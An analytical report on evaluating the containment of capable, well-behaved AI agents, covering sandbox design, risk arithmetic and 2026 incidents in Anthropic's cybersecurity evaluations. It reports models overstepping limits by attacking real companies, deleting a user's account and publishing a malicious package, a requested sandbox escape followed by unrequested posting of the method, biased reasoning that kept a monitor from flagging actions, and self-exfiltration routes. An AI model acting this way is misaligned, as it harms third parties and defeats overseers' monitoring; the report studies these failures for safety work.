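# Evaluating the containment of capable AI systems that show no misbehaviour under provocation

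## What does it mean to evaluate the containment of a well-behaved AI system?

In AI safety, containment is the set of technical and organisational barriers that limit what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Evaluating containment means finding out whether those barriers would hold. Operators usually learn of a gap when a system does something they have forbidden, and they then trace how it did so and repair the gap. Evaluation is harder when a system has the skill to get past its barriers but has behaved well in every test, because the operators have no failure to trace and must judge the barriers by other means.

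### Agents and the sandboxes around them

The systems at issue are AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, works through tasks with many uncertain steps, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or doing things on the web. An agent is built around a model, the trained network that produces text. Engineers add scaffolding, which is software that passes the model's requests to tools such as a command line and returns the results. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on that year's security incidents with agents, describes a loop in which the agent observes, plans, calls a tool, records the result and begins again. Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which does harm only if someone follows it, an agent's bad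 command takes effect as soon as it runs.

For this reason, developers and testers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can execute code without access to outside systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes software for building sandboxes. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a setup in which the model and the testing software stay outside the sandbox. The software sends in each command the model requests, so only the commands' effects occur inside. AISI grades isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code), host (whether it could break out onto the machine that runs the sandbox) and network (which outside systems it can contact, including the internet). A sandbox may be strict on one axis and loose on another. Choosing the settings is difficult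 because testers cannot easily predict which tools a model will need or how proficient it will be. When AISI released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident.

The boundary separates what a system can reach inside its sandbox from everything else. Scope is the set of systems and actions that a task authorises, whether or not the boundary enforces those limits. An agent under test may have permission to attack a simulated server but not to use the same attack on a real one. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* points out that the existence of a network connection does not show which of the two it leads to. A written instruction also does not restrain a running program until engineers have turned it into permissions and routes that the machines enforce.

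In 2026, there were cases in both directions where an AI system's boundary did not match its scope. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, and some of them used it for things outside their task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of the reverse, in which the company's Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

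### From confinement to containment

The idea of a barrier that works whatever the program inside it does predates AI agents by half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted rules that would stop any program from leaking data, even if some programs could no longer do their jobs under them. He wrote that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone imposes on it when it runs.

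Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program. He rejected it as impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information out. The workable rules let a confined program call trusted programs, so the trusted part of the system has to block every channel by which data could leave. Lampson listed half a dozen channels, including the program's bill, whose size could encode information. He conceded that nobody was likely to find a rigorous way of identifying every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Modern sandboxes have the same difficulty. The software that enforces their isolation has its own bugs, as *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) observes in its analysis of a sandbox escape.

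Lampson worried about data getting out, and researchers who took up the problem for AI also worried about actions. In 2016 James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed what they called the AGI containment problem, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with abilities as broad as a human's. They started from the concern that testing such a system might itself be unsafe, since many goals would give it reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something dangerous. They therefore asked how to build a container in which tests would be safe and reliable even if nobody knew the system's motivations or capabilities. Such a container cannot rely on the system behaving well. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) followed the survey and covers sandboxing software for intelligent programs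 of every level.

Many people doubted that AI systems could be contained. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". It also reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable. The proof is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns predicting what arbitrary programs will do, and an engineer can unplug a network cable without making that prediction.

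*Containment Verification* (2026) takes the engineer's approach, using mathematical proof. It places a layer of software between the agent and the outside world and proves that, whatever action the agent returns, the layer allows only effects that the policy permits. The result does not depend on the model's training, capability or alignment (how well its behaviour and goals match what its developers intended). But the proof assumes that every effect the agent can have passes through this layer, and the operating system and hardware underneath are audited rather than proven correct, so the containment still needs testing. Official guidance now takes the same position as the 2016 survey. In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, cautioned in *Securing AI testing environments* against managing the risk through prompts or a model's built-in safeguards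 alone.

### Capability, behaviour and containment

Testers can ask what a system is able to do, what it tends to do, and whether the barriers around it hold. The same task can test all three, with a different measurement for each. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes extensive use of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a piece of data, the flag, that testers have hidden on a target computer. Suppose the sandbox contains the agent's workstation and the target, and the instructions restrict the agent to those two machines.

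A capability evaluation counts the flags an agent finds. The testers set targets of rising difficulty, equip the agent well and look for the best it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. An agent that finds no flags has performed poorly, but it is hard to tell whether it lacks the competence.

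A behaviour evaluation can use the same two machines, but the flag hardly matters to the result. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it *tends* to do. Evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), although the two interact. In that paper's example, a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills would suggest.

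Provocation tests are the behaviour evaluations that matter most for containment. They give a system a motive and an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. In the capture-the-flag case, the testers might leave a copy of the answer on a third machine that the agent can reach but that is outside its scope, and see whether the agent takes it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) built a large test of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish the task.

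Scoring behaviour takes more care than counting flags, because an agent may do no harm simply because it is inept. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, in which institutes from nine governments and blocs tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly harmful, while others were harmless but hid a malicious instruction in a file or left out a detail the agent needed to act safely. The pass rate was the share of all tasks that human annotators marked as passes. In the tasks with missing details, an agent that could not use its tools failed, even if it did no harm. The annotators marked a run as not applicable when a technical fault made it impossible to tell whether the agent's next steps would have been safe.

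A containment evaluation tests what anyone or anything using the agent's workstation could reach, regardless of what the agent is inclined to do. Testers check whether a route to the third machine or to the internet exists, and whether the barrier blocks an attempt to use it. The attacker may be a human expert, a script, or a model instructed to break out, as in the benchmark of *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). Because the attempt may succeed, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a second, independently enforced boundary around the whole sandbox. It also recommends a separate verifier who determines from the evidence whether each control enforced its restriction.

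Now suppose that the agent captures the flag and never touches the third machine. The run is evidence of high capability and good behaviour, but it provides no evidence about containment because nothing tested the barrier.

### When good behaviour hides the state of the barriers

Capability and behaviour vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | No misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in tests |
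|---|---|---|
| Low capability | The agent keeps to its scope and could do little outside it | The agent tries to leave its scope and mostly fails |
| High capability | The agent keeps to its scope, though it might be able to get out | The agent tries to leave its scope and may succeed |

A weak agent that misbehaves is easy to learn from, since its clumsy attempts appear in the logs and seldom succeed. A weak agent that behaves well is little cause for worry, though its good behaviour can be falsely reassuring. *The Off-Support Barrier* says that earlier models did not carry out one attack of about thirty steps because they were incapable of it, not because they were aligned. A strong agent that misbehaves is the most dangerous of the four, but it also produces incidents that engineers can study.

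The rest of this report covers the remaining combination, high capability with good behaviour. We call a system compliant if it has followed its instructions and stated limits in every test so far.

Engineers ordinarily test a system, see how it fails and repair it, but containment tests on a well-behaved AI system may produce no failures to learn from. Let *p* be the chance that the agent pushes against the boundary in a given run, and *h* the chance that the boundary gives way when the agent pushes. The chance of a breach in that run is *p* × *h*. If *p* is zero, there will be no breaches whatever the value of *h*, so a thousand runs without a breach are equally consistent with a boundary that fails nine times in ten and one that fails once in a hundred. Even if the agent pushes once in a thousand runs on average, there is about a 40% chance of seeing no breach in a thousand runs with the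 boundary that fails nine times in ten.

*h* also depends on more than the boundary, since it rises with the skill of whoever is trying to cross it. *The Off-Support Barrier* notes that designers of classical sandboxes had in mind buggy code or an impatient human, not a tireless, highly capable system with a large computing budget. A barrier that held against last year's clumsy agents may therefore fail against more skilled ones.

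Lampson noticed a related asymmetry. Customers can tell that a program works badly when it gives them wrong answers, but a program that leaks information generally leaves no sign. Evaluating a compliant system is harder still, because the containment may be weak even if nothing has leaked yet.

Full compliance is also an idealisation that the best current models only approach. In Siren's deliberately tempting sandboxes, O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. But Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports for the French technology site Clubic that the newest models misused the credentials or files they found in only 0.6 to 1.6% of tests, against 25.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. These rates were measured under temptation, so they provide little evidence of how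 often the same thing happens in ordinary work. They also depend on what the model has been told. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

Even a spotless record shows only how a system has behaved so far. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The following August, AISI reported the incident in which agents with internet access "took sustained action against real people" beyond the remit of their task (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The earlier statement was accurate about the tests AISI had run by then, and AISI had cautioned in 2024 that the science was too young for an evaluation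 to certify any system as safe.

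## Where does the risk come from if the system behaves well?

A well-behaved system rarely tries to do anything harmful. But the risk it poses also depends on how likely it is to succeed when it does try, how much damage it would do and how much work people give it. All three tend to increase as systems become more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that, for its newest model, these increases had outweighed the improvement in behaviour.

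### Attempt and success

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used heavily and which the company released only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is an assessment of whether the model might act autonomously in ways that later contribute to serious harm. Its method is simple. For the model to cause harm, it must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic assessed the two parts separately. For the first, it studied the model's alignment, using behavioural audits, training data and records of the model's use inside the company. For the second, it studied whether monitoring and security would stop an attempt. It gave the results in words, such as "moderate confidence", but the reasoning amounts to multiplying two probabilities:

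risk per task = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The probability of a breach calculated earlier, *p* × *h*, covers the special case in which the harmful action is crossing the boundary. In general, a harmful action succeeds if it gets past every safeguard, including any people and programs that monitor the work and could intervene.

A model that attempts harm less often can still be riskier if its attempts are more likely to succeed. In an invented example, an older model attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks and succeeds 1% of the time, so it does harm once in 100,000 tasks. A newer model makes an attempt only once in 10,000 tasks but succeeds 50% of the time, so it does harm once in 20,000 tasks, five times as often as the older one.

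The developer will probably also give the better-behaved model more work, and may check that work less often. Suppose the workload grows tenfold and lighter supervision raises the success rate from 50% to 80%.

| Imaginary case | Tasks per month | Attempts per month | Success rate | Expected harmful successes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Newer model, same work | 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
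| Newer model, ten times the work | 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Newer model, ten times the work, less supervision | 100,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The monthly risk is now 80 times what it was with the older model. To return to the earlier risk without changing the barriers, the developer would have to train the newer model until it made an attempt only once in 800,000 tasks. If the model's behaviour stayed the same, the developer would have to strengthen the barriers until only 1% of its attempts succeeded, as with the older model.

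The newer model's attempts also provide less warning. The older model fails 99 times for every success, and each failure is a chance for someone to notice. The newer model, with a 50% success rate, fails only once per success. Anthropic relies on such warnings in its own assessment. It expects that if the model tried and failed to copy itself to an outside computer, monitoring would probably detect the failure in time for staff to add protections. This is a good argument if the model usually fails, but it becomes weaker as the success rate rises.

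The two probabilities also affect each other. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's abilities and test results, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. These attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, for example because its sandbox was too restrictive. Tightening a barrier can therefore provoke more attempts even as it makes each one less likely to succeed. However, Anthropic also believes that sandboxing makes a model without malign goals somewhat less inclined to take dangerous actions, so a tighter barrier could instead reduce attempts.

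A model might also wait for good opportunities to misbehave, which would make its success rate higher than tests on average tasks suggest. Anthropic tested this by telling Mythos Preview to carry out secret side tasks only when it was confident of going unnoticed. In one set of tests, the model then attempted only one task and went unnoticed in about 35% of its attempts, much more often than usual. In another set, the same instruction lowered its success rate, so the evidence that it can pick good opportunities is weak.

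### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Anthropic found Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin on essentially every measure it had. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain. The extra skill and scope can more than cancel out the extra caution.

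Anthropic gave three reasons why the same holds for models. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on bad intentions or dangerously misunderstands a request, and Mythos Preview was exceptionally strong in cybersecurity. It often chooses methods that ordinary users would find unintuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. And because it usually works well alone, people have an incentive to give it more powerful tools and watch it less closely.

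None of these reasons implies that the model attempts harm more often. The second and third raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, while the first concerns the size of the damage, which the two-part product leaves out. Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, made damage a separate factor. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it multiplies the probability that a given kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true but hard to use unless someone can measure the terms. The same criticism applies to the two-part version. It is useful for showing which evidence bears on which factor, but evaluators shouldn't use it to turn guesses into a precise figure.

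The third reason is that people can choose to supervise a model less when it behaves better, although they could keep supervision at the old level. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they came to use it broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than they had given earlier models. The practice continued with later models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August the company was heavily using Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor for coding, agentic work and data generation.

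In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) consider the comparison with a guide faulty because climbers choose their guide and can stay off the mountain. They instead liken the public to passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine and to some extent the plane itself. They are right about consent, since the owner of a server that an escaped agent reaches never agreed to the risk. But the arithmetic is the same for an aircraft as for a guide, so the criticism does not refute the paired claims.

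The evidence that the model behaved better was strong but limited. Anthropic found that every version it had used was less risky than other recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, on all assessments that separated the model's inclinations from its abilities. But it also observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. A 24-hour round of alignment tests before the model's internal release had missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic describes the incidents as generally reckless, meaning that the model appeared to ignore stated or common-sense safety constraints. In one case, a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

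The evidence about barriers was weaker, and Anthropic's low estimate of the risk of a containment breach depended more on the model's good behaviour than on barriers. Anthropic examined six routes to serious harm, two of which directly concern containment. In one, the model copies its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to an outside computer and runs there. In the other, it sets up an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic rated how much each safeguard or other mitigating factor contributed to its confidence. For these two routes, it rated all the monitoring and security factors as weak. It gave moderate ratings to the model's lack of inclination to copy itself out or misuse an unmonitored copy, and to the limited damage an outside copy could do.

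Anthropic acknowledged that its sandboxes for training and evaluation were sometimes misconfigured in ways that might let an attacker as competent as Mythos Preview escape, although staff were increasingly using the model to find the weak points. For the most autonomous internal work, the company used either a sandbox or a classifier, a program that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic had not evaluated either safeguard against the six routes, and thought the model could probably bypass at least one of the two safeguards.

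Tests by outside partners suggest that a model's chance of escaping a sandbox depends heavily on how well the sandbox is maintained. According to Anthropic, an early version of the model was highly capable of escaping sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or configuration errors. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. However, the tests limited how much text the model could process, and its results were still improving at that limit, so its failure in the harder test does not show that such a sandbox would hold indefinitely.

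Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It added that a much more capable model with similar inclinations would probably get a higher rating, so safeguards have to improve faster than before to keep the risk at the same level. In August it raised its rating from very low to low, which it later attributed to increased uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

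### An escape that the user requested

An incident with an earlier version of Mythos Preview shows why evaluators need to separate the two factors. In a behavioural test, Anthropic gave the model a secured sandbox computer that was meant to reach only a few predetermined services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but technically public websites, which Anthropic describes as an effort to demonstrate its success.

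The user had asked for the escape and the message, but nobody had asked for the publication. The escape is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would try to get out unprompted, but it shows directly that the barrier failed against a system of this ability. The publication is evidence about the model's behaviour, and it created a separate risk because anyone who found the pages could have learned how to get past the barrier.

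Verma and Tkeshelashvili give the escape as an example of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions", without mentioning that the user had ordered it. This conflates the escape with the publication, which the user had not requested, and the two need different remedies. Better training might have prevented the publication, but it would not have repaired the sandbox, and another person or program could still have escaped. If the model had stopped after sending the email, it would have done exactly what the user asked, and the engineers would have had the same flaw to fix.

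Anthropic does not regard the incident as a full escape from containment. The sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and that system has significant additional security. The model did not demonstrate that it could reach any other internal system or its own weights, which it would need to operate fully independently of the company. The barrier between the sandbox and the internet failed, but the incident provides little evidence about how well the barrier protecting the weights would hold, because nobody had told the model to go after them.

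### Honest mistakes and intentional misuse

In the April report, Anthropic considered actions that go against Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, and other actions that are self-evidently undesirable. It included harm that the model does not intend if the harm is a side effect of a misaligned action. It excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse.

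This definition leaves out part of the risk for an ordinary model, and may leave out most of it for a compliant system. If a system never attempts a misaligned action, the product is zero. The remaining risk comes from the chance that this estimate of zero is wrong, and from whatever the definition excludes.

In the capture-the-flag exercise, suppose the testers tell the agent that every machine it can reach belongs to the exercise, but an engineer has accidentally left a connection open to a real company's server. The agent finds the server and attacks it. It has followed its instructions and acted on a false belief that the testers gave it. A thorough agent is more likely to make this kind of mistake because it keeps looking after trying the obvious target, which makes it more likely to find the open connection.

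A person with access to the agent could also misuse it to reach the same server. They might describe a real break-in as an authorised exercise, and an agent that believed them would help. Its good behaviour would then benefit the attacker, because it would carry out the task reliably and stay within the limits the attacker set.

Another invented example shows how much the exclusions can matter. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks an agent makes one misaligned attempt to cross the boundary and reaches it another five times through honest mistakes. Perfect alignment training would prevent one of these six encounters with the boundary. Halving the chance that the boundary fails would halve the expected breaches from both causes. The boundary works the same way whatever brought the agent there, which is the main reason to evaluate it separately from the agent's motives.

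Anthropic examined some of what the risk report excludes. In its tests of cooperation with human misuse, success rates were less than half those of Opus 4.6. To catch mistakes, it had people review the model's work, validate important results and check code for bugs. Anthropic counted these processes as a moderate protection against deliberately poor work on safety research, because a check that catches innocent errors may also catch deliberate ones. They are less useful against a mistaken attack on an outside server, which does its damage before anyone reviews the result. They also don't provide an estimate of how often honest mistakes would bring an agent to the boundary.

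It is also hard to distinguish a mistake from misalignment. The model that stopped everyone's evaluations had received specific warnings, so Anthropic called its action reckless. Without the warnings, the same action would have looked like an honest mistake, and the researchers would have lost the same work. Anthropic doesn't fully separate the two either when it explains why capable models are riskier, since it counts dangerous misunderstandings of a user's request as one source of misaligned intentions.

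The August report again excluded honest mistakes, and Mowshowitz objects that this misses harm that an AI causes incidentally while pursuing something else. He thinks most of the harm from that summer's failures at OpenAI was of this kind. He also cites an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which a system carelessly starts other agents that turn out to be misaligned. The first system only made a mistake, but the result may be as bad as if it had meant harm. Excluding mistakes is reasonable in an assessment of misaligned intentions, but the objection is sound for containment, because an operator who wants to know whether an agent will get out has to consider mistakes too.

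### Is a dangerous but well-behaved system a contradiction?

Some readers will object that a system which causes harm has, by definition, behaved badly. The objection could rest on the definition in the Effective Altruism Forum post *When Is Misalignment Just a Bug*, which calls an AI system aligned if it reliably does what its principals (the people it acts for) intend, within the constraints they impose, across the situations in which it is deployed. No tester intends an attack on a stranger's server. By that definition, the agent in the capture-the-flag example was misaligned even if it followed its instructions faithfully, and an aligned agent would not have made the attack.

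The objection does not apply to Anthropic's paired claims, which compare one model with others. The best-aligned model so far can still be imperfectly aligned, and its rare failures can be worse than the frequent failures of a weaker model. The objection is stronger against the idea that a compliant system can be dangerous. But compliance refers only to how a system behaved in tests, whereas the broad definition of alignment covers every situation in deployment, including untested ones. After a breach, one may fairly conclude that the system was never aligned in the broad sense, but its record before the breach would have looked the same if it had been.

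The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, avoids the dispute with a narrower definition based on how the model arrives at its output. Under this definition, a specific computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person "with full understanding of the situation" would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution. Mowshowitz takes this to exclude honest mistakes, but the wording doesn't make clear what "full understanding" covers. If it covers only the model's reasoning, the reasonable person would see an agent doing its assigned exercise and find nothing wrong. If it also covers the fact that the server is real, they would see an illegal attack.

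The definition of misalignment affects what evaluators have to measure, though not how many harmful events occur. If mistakes count as misalignment, P(attempt) must include them, and a provocation test is not enough to estimate it. Such a test records whether a system gives in to temptation, and an agent may act on a false belief without being tempted. If mistakes do not count, a provocation test is better suited to estimating P(attempt), but evaluators need a separate estimate for mistakes.

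Even under the broad definition, a harmful act is not misaligned if the principal intends the harm. An agent that helps its user break into a company is doing what that user wants. The requested sandbox escape had a harmless purpose, but there too the model was doing what its user wanted until it began publishing, and the barrier still failed.

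## Were the 2026 breaches failures of containment or of behaviour?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. Some of the disclosures seemed to fit the hypothetical case of an agent that follows its instructions and attacks a stranger's server by mistake. If so, a compliant system can cause harm just by being thorough, and the barriers were at fault. Anthropic first explained its own incidents in roughly this way, but changed its view about six weeks later.

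### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. The company had searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The search missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. In September, Anthropic reported that a much wider scan, of about 481 million records, had found no other case as severe.

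All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside firm. According to each prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. The models had their ordinary safety training but ran without the public versions' misuse filters, as is standard in tests of hacking ability. There were seven runs in total, and in each one a single copy of a model worked actively for about 10 to 34 hours.

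| Model | Runs | How it came to a real target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not end the task | It broke into a third party's system, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | It downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account |
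| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It tried to reach its target through a public software repository | Fifteen outside machines installed its malicious package, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down on a 24-hour timer, and it went looking for the flag elsewhere | It broke into one unrelated organisation's system, then stopped |

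Mythos 5's package did less damage than would be expected from the number of machines that installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them, and the repository removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

### Anthropic's explanation in July

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, a harness being the software that runs a model through a test. The models had been told to attack a target in a capture-the-flag exercise, and the testers had told them that nothing real was within reach. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that anything had gone wrong. None of Anthropic's models had deliberately tried to escape. They had used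 a path that was already open, whereas OpenAI's had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. The newest of the three Anthropic models then known to be involved had stopped by itself when it identified its target as real, which Anthropic cautiously took as a hopeful sign.

Some facts in the same report did not fit this explanation well. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

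The July explanation relied on what the models wrote before each action. When Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated, Anthropic took this to be what the model believed and why it attacked. But a model's written justification can have little influence on what it does. The two possibilities lead to different predictions. A model that attacks because it sincerely believes the internet is simulated should stop when it gets good evidence to the contrary, while one that is mainly set on finishing the task should find a way around the evidence.

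### Altered transcripts and separate copies

Researchers can test this by editing a transcript, the full record of a run, and restarting the model from any point in it. Anthropic did this at two points in Mythos 5's run. At the later one, the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When the researchers added signs there that the internet was real, the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs, much the same as without the added signs.

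Mythos 5 stopped trying the original route only when it was told outright that a host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of re-runs. The July explanation was therefore partly right, since certainty about the real internet did affect what Mythos 5 did. But a careful agent would not publish a malicious package if there were even a one-in-ten chance that strangers' machines would run it, and Mythos 5 seems to have treated any remaining doubt that the internet was real as permission to go ahead.

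A second experiment tested whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of them as real. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the outputs as real in only about 1% of cases, described them as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

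This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies had not read the false assurance that there was no internet access, and an unbiased reader who trusted that assurance would also have doubted the first few signs. But each further sign should have weakened that doubt. If the assurance made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent signs would make the two about equally likely, since 2^10 is 1,024. Real signs are not fully independent, because a simulation that can fake one website convincingly can probably fake another. More than ten would therefore be needed, but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in which it could have encountered them.

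Over those actions the model admitted doubt less often. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to near 15% by about the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around the 1,400th. Over that period the model had put more and more work into the plan, while the evidence had not become weaker.

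The model's answers were also inconsistent. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its operators would not read the answer. Anthropic calls this effect small and found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words produced some signs of doubts it had not written down, but their output can be false, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak.

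Anthropic concluded that the incidents reflected two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. The company had seen both before. Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business exercise after earlier calling it unethical. But the incidents changed Anthropic's view of how serious the consequences could be.

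Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it now regrets leaving some exercises it had prepared out of the final training of Mythos 5. In these exercises, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting this. Anthropic omitted them because it doubted their quality and saw weak signs that they made the model lazy. Staff found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that the omission probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour, and that the exercises were not a particular cause of laziness. Developers want an agent that doesn't give up easily, but this one seems to have lacked the judgement to know when to stop.

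Biased reasoning also weakens monitoring, a barrier outside the model. One of Anthropic's monitors, a program that reads transcripts afterwards for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the record of its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had argued that everything was simulated, which made the monitor less likely to flag the actions.

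### Models that did respond

The case against Mythos 5 does not apply unchanged to the other three models. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company it had found as real. It wrongly assumed that the company had arranged with the organisers to be part of the exercise, because the company's site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name.

When the researchers re-ran the transcript with a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's systems in about 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. These figures include runs in which the model only read pages or data. More intrusive actions, such as changing data or trying to get past a login, fell from about 21% to 2% with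 the banner alone.

Opus 4.7 therefore responded to signs that it lacked authorisation, so it is hard to describe it as determined to attack. It was still negligent, because it could work out the limits of its authorisation when questioned and could have done so before it deleted anything. Only 1.5% of re-runs included reasoning about who owned the site or had authorised the attack. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes three times out of four. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not extend that far.

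The internal research model took more care at first. After its target disappeared, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to a real system, while the model itself had read only 31% that way. It then attacked systems it took for other competitors' targets, until it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

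In July, the model's backing off looked like the good behaviour Anthropic wanted, but the re-runs made it look more like luck. When researchers restarted the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time, and would almost certainly have stopped eventually. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The recognition did matter, because the model never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one.

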